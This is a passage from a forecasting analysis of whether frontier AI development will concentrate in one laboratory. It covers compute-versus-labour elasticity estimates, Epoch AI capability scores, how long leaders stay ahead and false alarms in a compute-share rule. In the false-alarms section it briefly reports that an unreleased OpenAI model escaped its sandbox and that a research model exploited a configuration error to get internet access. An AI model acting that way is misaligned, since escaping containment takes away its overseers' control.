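Compute could matter more once AI systems do much of the research. A developer would then have plenty of research labour, and if labour and compute are complements, the number of chips available to test ideas would limit its progress. This limit would be weaker if the two are substitutes, because clever researchers could get by with fewer or smaller experiments.

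Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity is above 1 if the two are substitutes and below 1 if they are complements.

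Their first model gave 2.58, which suggested that compute and labour were good substitutes. The second measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, and gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The estimates differ because the price of a single operation fell sharply relative to wages, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages as models grew.

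There is some reason to prefer the second model. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first model had been correct, adding training compute to it should not have changed its answer. But they had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of frontier experiments a laboratory could run never changed, which is a serious weakness in a model about frontier experiments. They also had only 27 observations.

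Even if compute and labour are complements, automation could speed up research a great deal. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case with an elasticity of about 0.83. In that case, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers using today's compute would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. If the two inputs start with equal weight, the same formula caps the speed-up at 4 times for an elasticity of 0.67 and at about 1,000 times for 0.91. The cap is therefore very sensitive to the elasticity, which nobody has measured well.

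Henry Josephson and his team at the University of Chicago's XLab found evidence that the algorithmic improvements most helpful at large scale are roughly the ones that take the most compute to find and test. That would favour whichever developer has the most chips.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories randomly vary how much staff and compute research teams get and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers or twice the compute. Ho and Whitfill also think experiments would add more than further argument over the existing data.

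Two recent models address whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for this to happen, each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the gain at 9% since coding agents arrived, though they think it has been rising. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. His model covers the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out limits on experiments and training, so the true chance may well be lower.

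If experiments are the bottleneck in AI research, a developer with most of the compute should be hard to catch, and a crossing deserves a high likelihood ratio. If they aren't, a laboratory whose AI systems are better at research could pull ahead without the most chips, though compute would still matter because those systems run on chips too. The rule counts only final training runs, not experiments or internal AI use, so a forecaster who expects automated research to decide the race should also watch computing capacity.

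### Rich developers that did not lead

Developers with plenty of compute have often failed to lead. Using Epoch AI's speculative compute estimates, the formula predicts that xAI's Grok 4 would score about 13 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored about three points lower.

The pattern is similar for capacity. By Epoch AI's central estimates, Google DeepMind had a third more capacity than Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Meta's laboratory had only about 16% less. Yet by June 2026 both trailed Anthropic by about six points.

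Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts five companies that could afford to develop a frontier model and argues that three of them got poor value for their money. It blames Meta's poor return on leadership turnover and dysfunction. It says xAI was losing key staff and couldn't make use of Colossus 1, and that Google had money, talent, data and chips but seemed to be held back by its many established products. This is one commentator's judgement and is harsh on Google, whose Gemini 3 Pro briefly had the highest ECI score in late 2025. However, the capacity figures support the basic point that a company can own many chips and use them badly.

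The leading model on the index also changes often. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and June 2026. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Its successors led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest of them, at 98 days.

However, a new leading model doesn't always mean a new leading developer. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI led for 194 consecutive days. On the scores in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI also appears to have led for nearly the whole year from June 2025 to June 2026, interrupted for about three weeks by Gemini 3 Pro. The seven-week median is therefore weaker evidence of fierce competition between companies than it appears, because some of the lead changes were between OpenAI's own models.

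OpenAI's lead was often tiny, though. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even when it is well within the margin of error. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

More compute helps a developer, but the developer can easily waste that advantage. Competition can therefore still be close when the leader's share is slightly above 60%, especially if the leader has one large rival.

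### False alarms

A developer can cause a false crossing by using compute wastefully. If Grok 4 and GPT-5 had been the only documented models of their period, xAI would have had 88% of the training compute but the weaker model. The measurement would have been right, but a forecaster who concluded from it that xAI was pulling away from its rivals would have been wrong.

A rival's pause can also raise the leader's share. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, and The Tribune's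 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the second pause lasted 11 days.

Pauses this short shouldn't matter much. Two weeks in August and 11 days in September would total about 27% of the quarter. Even if OpenAI normally did 30% of all frontier training and made up none of the lost work, a competitor would already need a share of about 55% for the pauses to lift it above 60%. It would then have to stay above 60% for a second quarter.

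However, the rule assigns training runs to quarters by release date, which can magnify the effect of a short delay. Half the compute for a model due on 25 September would count towards January to March and half towards April to June. If an 11-day delay pushed the release into October, the compute would instead be split equally between April to June and July to September, and the January to March total would fall by half a training run.

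A long pause is harder to interpret. A laboratory that stops voluntarily but keeps its staff and chips can still build a frontier model, so it still counts as one of the three organisations in the forecast. If it stays out for several years, it may lose that ability, and a crossing during those years would then be a correct warning.

Changes in disclosure can cause false alarms too. Suppose A has 40 units of documented compute, B has 35 and C has 25. If B stops publishing, A's share of documented compute jumps from 40% to 62%. The forecaster can spot this from the total, which has fallen by about a third in a field where training compute normally grows by almost half every quarter. Before reacting to a crossing, the forecaster should check whether the leader's compute rose or other developers stopped disclosing theirs.

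### Concentration without a crossing

One laboratory could pull ahead through better methods even if compute stayed evenly divided. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 10 each year. These are competing estimates for the whole field, but they can illustrate a private lead. If one of five laboratories with equal compute improved its methods tenfold a year and kept them secret, while the others improved theirs threefold, its compute would be 11 times as effective as each rival's after two years. That is a lead of about 16 ECI points, but the laboratory's measured share of compute would still be 20%.

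If a laboratory secretly kept its best model for its own researchers, the rule would also leave out that model's training run. The laboratory's measured share might even fall as its real lead grew.

Two developers may also dominate frontier training compute while each holds less than 60% of it. If they agreed to share research or limit competition, the rule would still count them separately unless one controlled the other.

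This possibility should lower the 0.5 in the opening example. Suppose the chance of a crossing is 0.8 if one developer pulls away and 0.1 if two do. If the forecaster thinks two pulling away is three times as likely as one, the overall chance of a crossing in a concentrating world is 0.275. A crossing would then lower the forecaster's 80% to 42%, while the absence of one would raise it only to 84%. These figures may be more realistic than the original ones, given how closely matched OpenAI and Anthropic are.

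Compute shares do not show whether laboratories depend on the same supplier. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main cloud suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's, so by that list no single cloud company could cut off both.

### Other indicators to watch

The number of developers close to the best model is probably the most useful addition, because it bears directly on the forecast. These are the best scores in Epoch AI's table as of mid-June 2026:

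| Developer | Best model | ECI score | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | 149.7 | 11.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 12.4 |

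Two developers are within 5 points of the leader and seven are within 10, so the forecaster has to decide in advance how large a gap still counts as close. Ten points is reasonable because it is a little less than a year of progress at OpenAI's recent pace. The top seven developers had also all passed the best model of June 2025, which scored below 150. On this evidence, the forecast was comfortably true in mid-2026, though OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since.

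Benchmark scores can overstate how capable some developers' models are. Epoch AI warns that companies can tune their models to particular tests and may report results selectively. It also refits the index as new data arrive, which shifts old scores slightly. Counts that depend on developers near the edge of the chosen distance therefore deserve little weight.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. With a 14-month gap, no Chinese developer would meet the forecast's one-year condition. The forecast could still hold, because four of the seven developers within 10 points are American, but fewer of the remaining developers could drop out before it failed.

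When measuring how long a leader stays ahead, the forecaster should count by developer and ignore differences within the margin of error. If one developer stayed clearly ahead for a full year, that would be a strong sign of concentration. No developer has held such a lead since GPT-4.

Revenue indicates who may be able to buy the next generation of chips. PYMNTS (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's annual rate was near $50 billion. If Anthropic's quarterly revenue is multiplied by four, it has about 57% of the two companies' combined revenue. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's. But Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) gives a much higher figure for OpenAI, which would make the two about equal. Either way, the balance changed within a year, so a large share of revenue in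 one quarter is weak evidence of who will dominate in 2030.

Use is harder to measure. Second Thoughts cites an informal survey in which fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Gemini for coding. Such a survey can show what a group of programmers likes, but not a developer's share of all AI use.

These indicators can change how much a crossing should move a forecast. Suppose a crossing has lowered a forecaster's confidence in distributed development from 80% to 29%, but seven developers are still within 10 points of the leader. If, given a crossing, a field this close is four times as likely in a distributed world as in a concentrating one, the odds of a distributed world rise from 0.4 to 1.6, which brings confidence back up to 62%.

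### After an apparent crossing

The forecaster should settle four matters before changing the forecast:

1. **Attribution.** Confirm which laboratory directed each large run and that nobody has counted a base model twice. Check too for recent mergers.
2. **Other definitions.** Recalculate the share using capacity, research compute where figures exist, a different minimum run size and a four-quarter total. A leader above 60% on most of these is much stronger evidence than one that crosses on a single definition.
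3. **Missing data.** Work out the lowest and highest shares that undocumented compute allows. If the range includes 60%, record the result as unresolved.
4. **The update.** Choose a likelihood ratio that reflects the first three checks, apply it once, and then consider the other indicators. Write down the reasons so that a later reader can see which assumption did the work.

An unresolved result should usually change one's mind very little. It would matter more if developers were hiding their compute because the race had become more concentrated, but companies have many other reasons for secrecy.

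xAI's possible crossing in early 2025 shows how this would go. Attribution is simple, since xAI trained Grok 4 itself. The other definitions point firmly the other way, because xAI had the least capacity of the five laboratories, and the missing figures for its rivals leave its share of training compute unresolved. Grok 4 did not top the capabilities index on release either. A forecaster might reasonably put the chance of such a result at 0.25 in a concentrating world and 0.2 in a distributed one, which would lower 80% to 76%.
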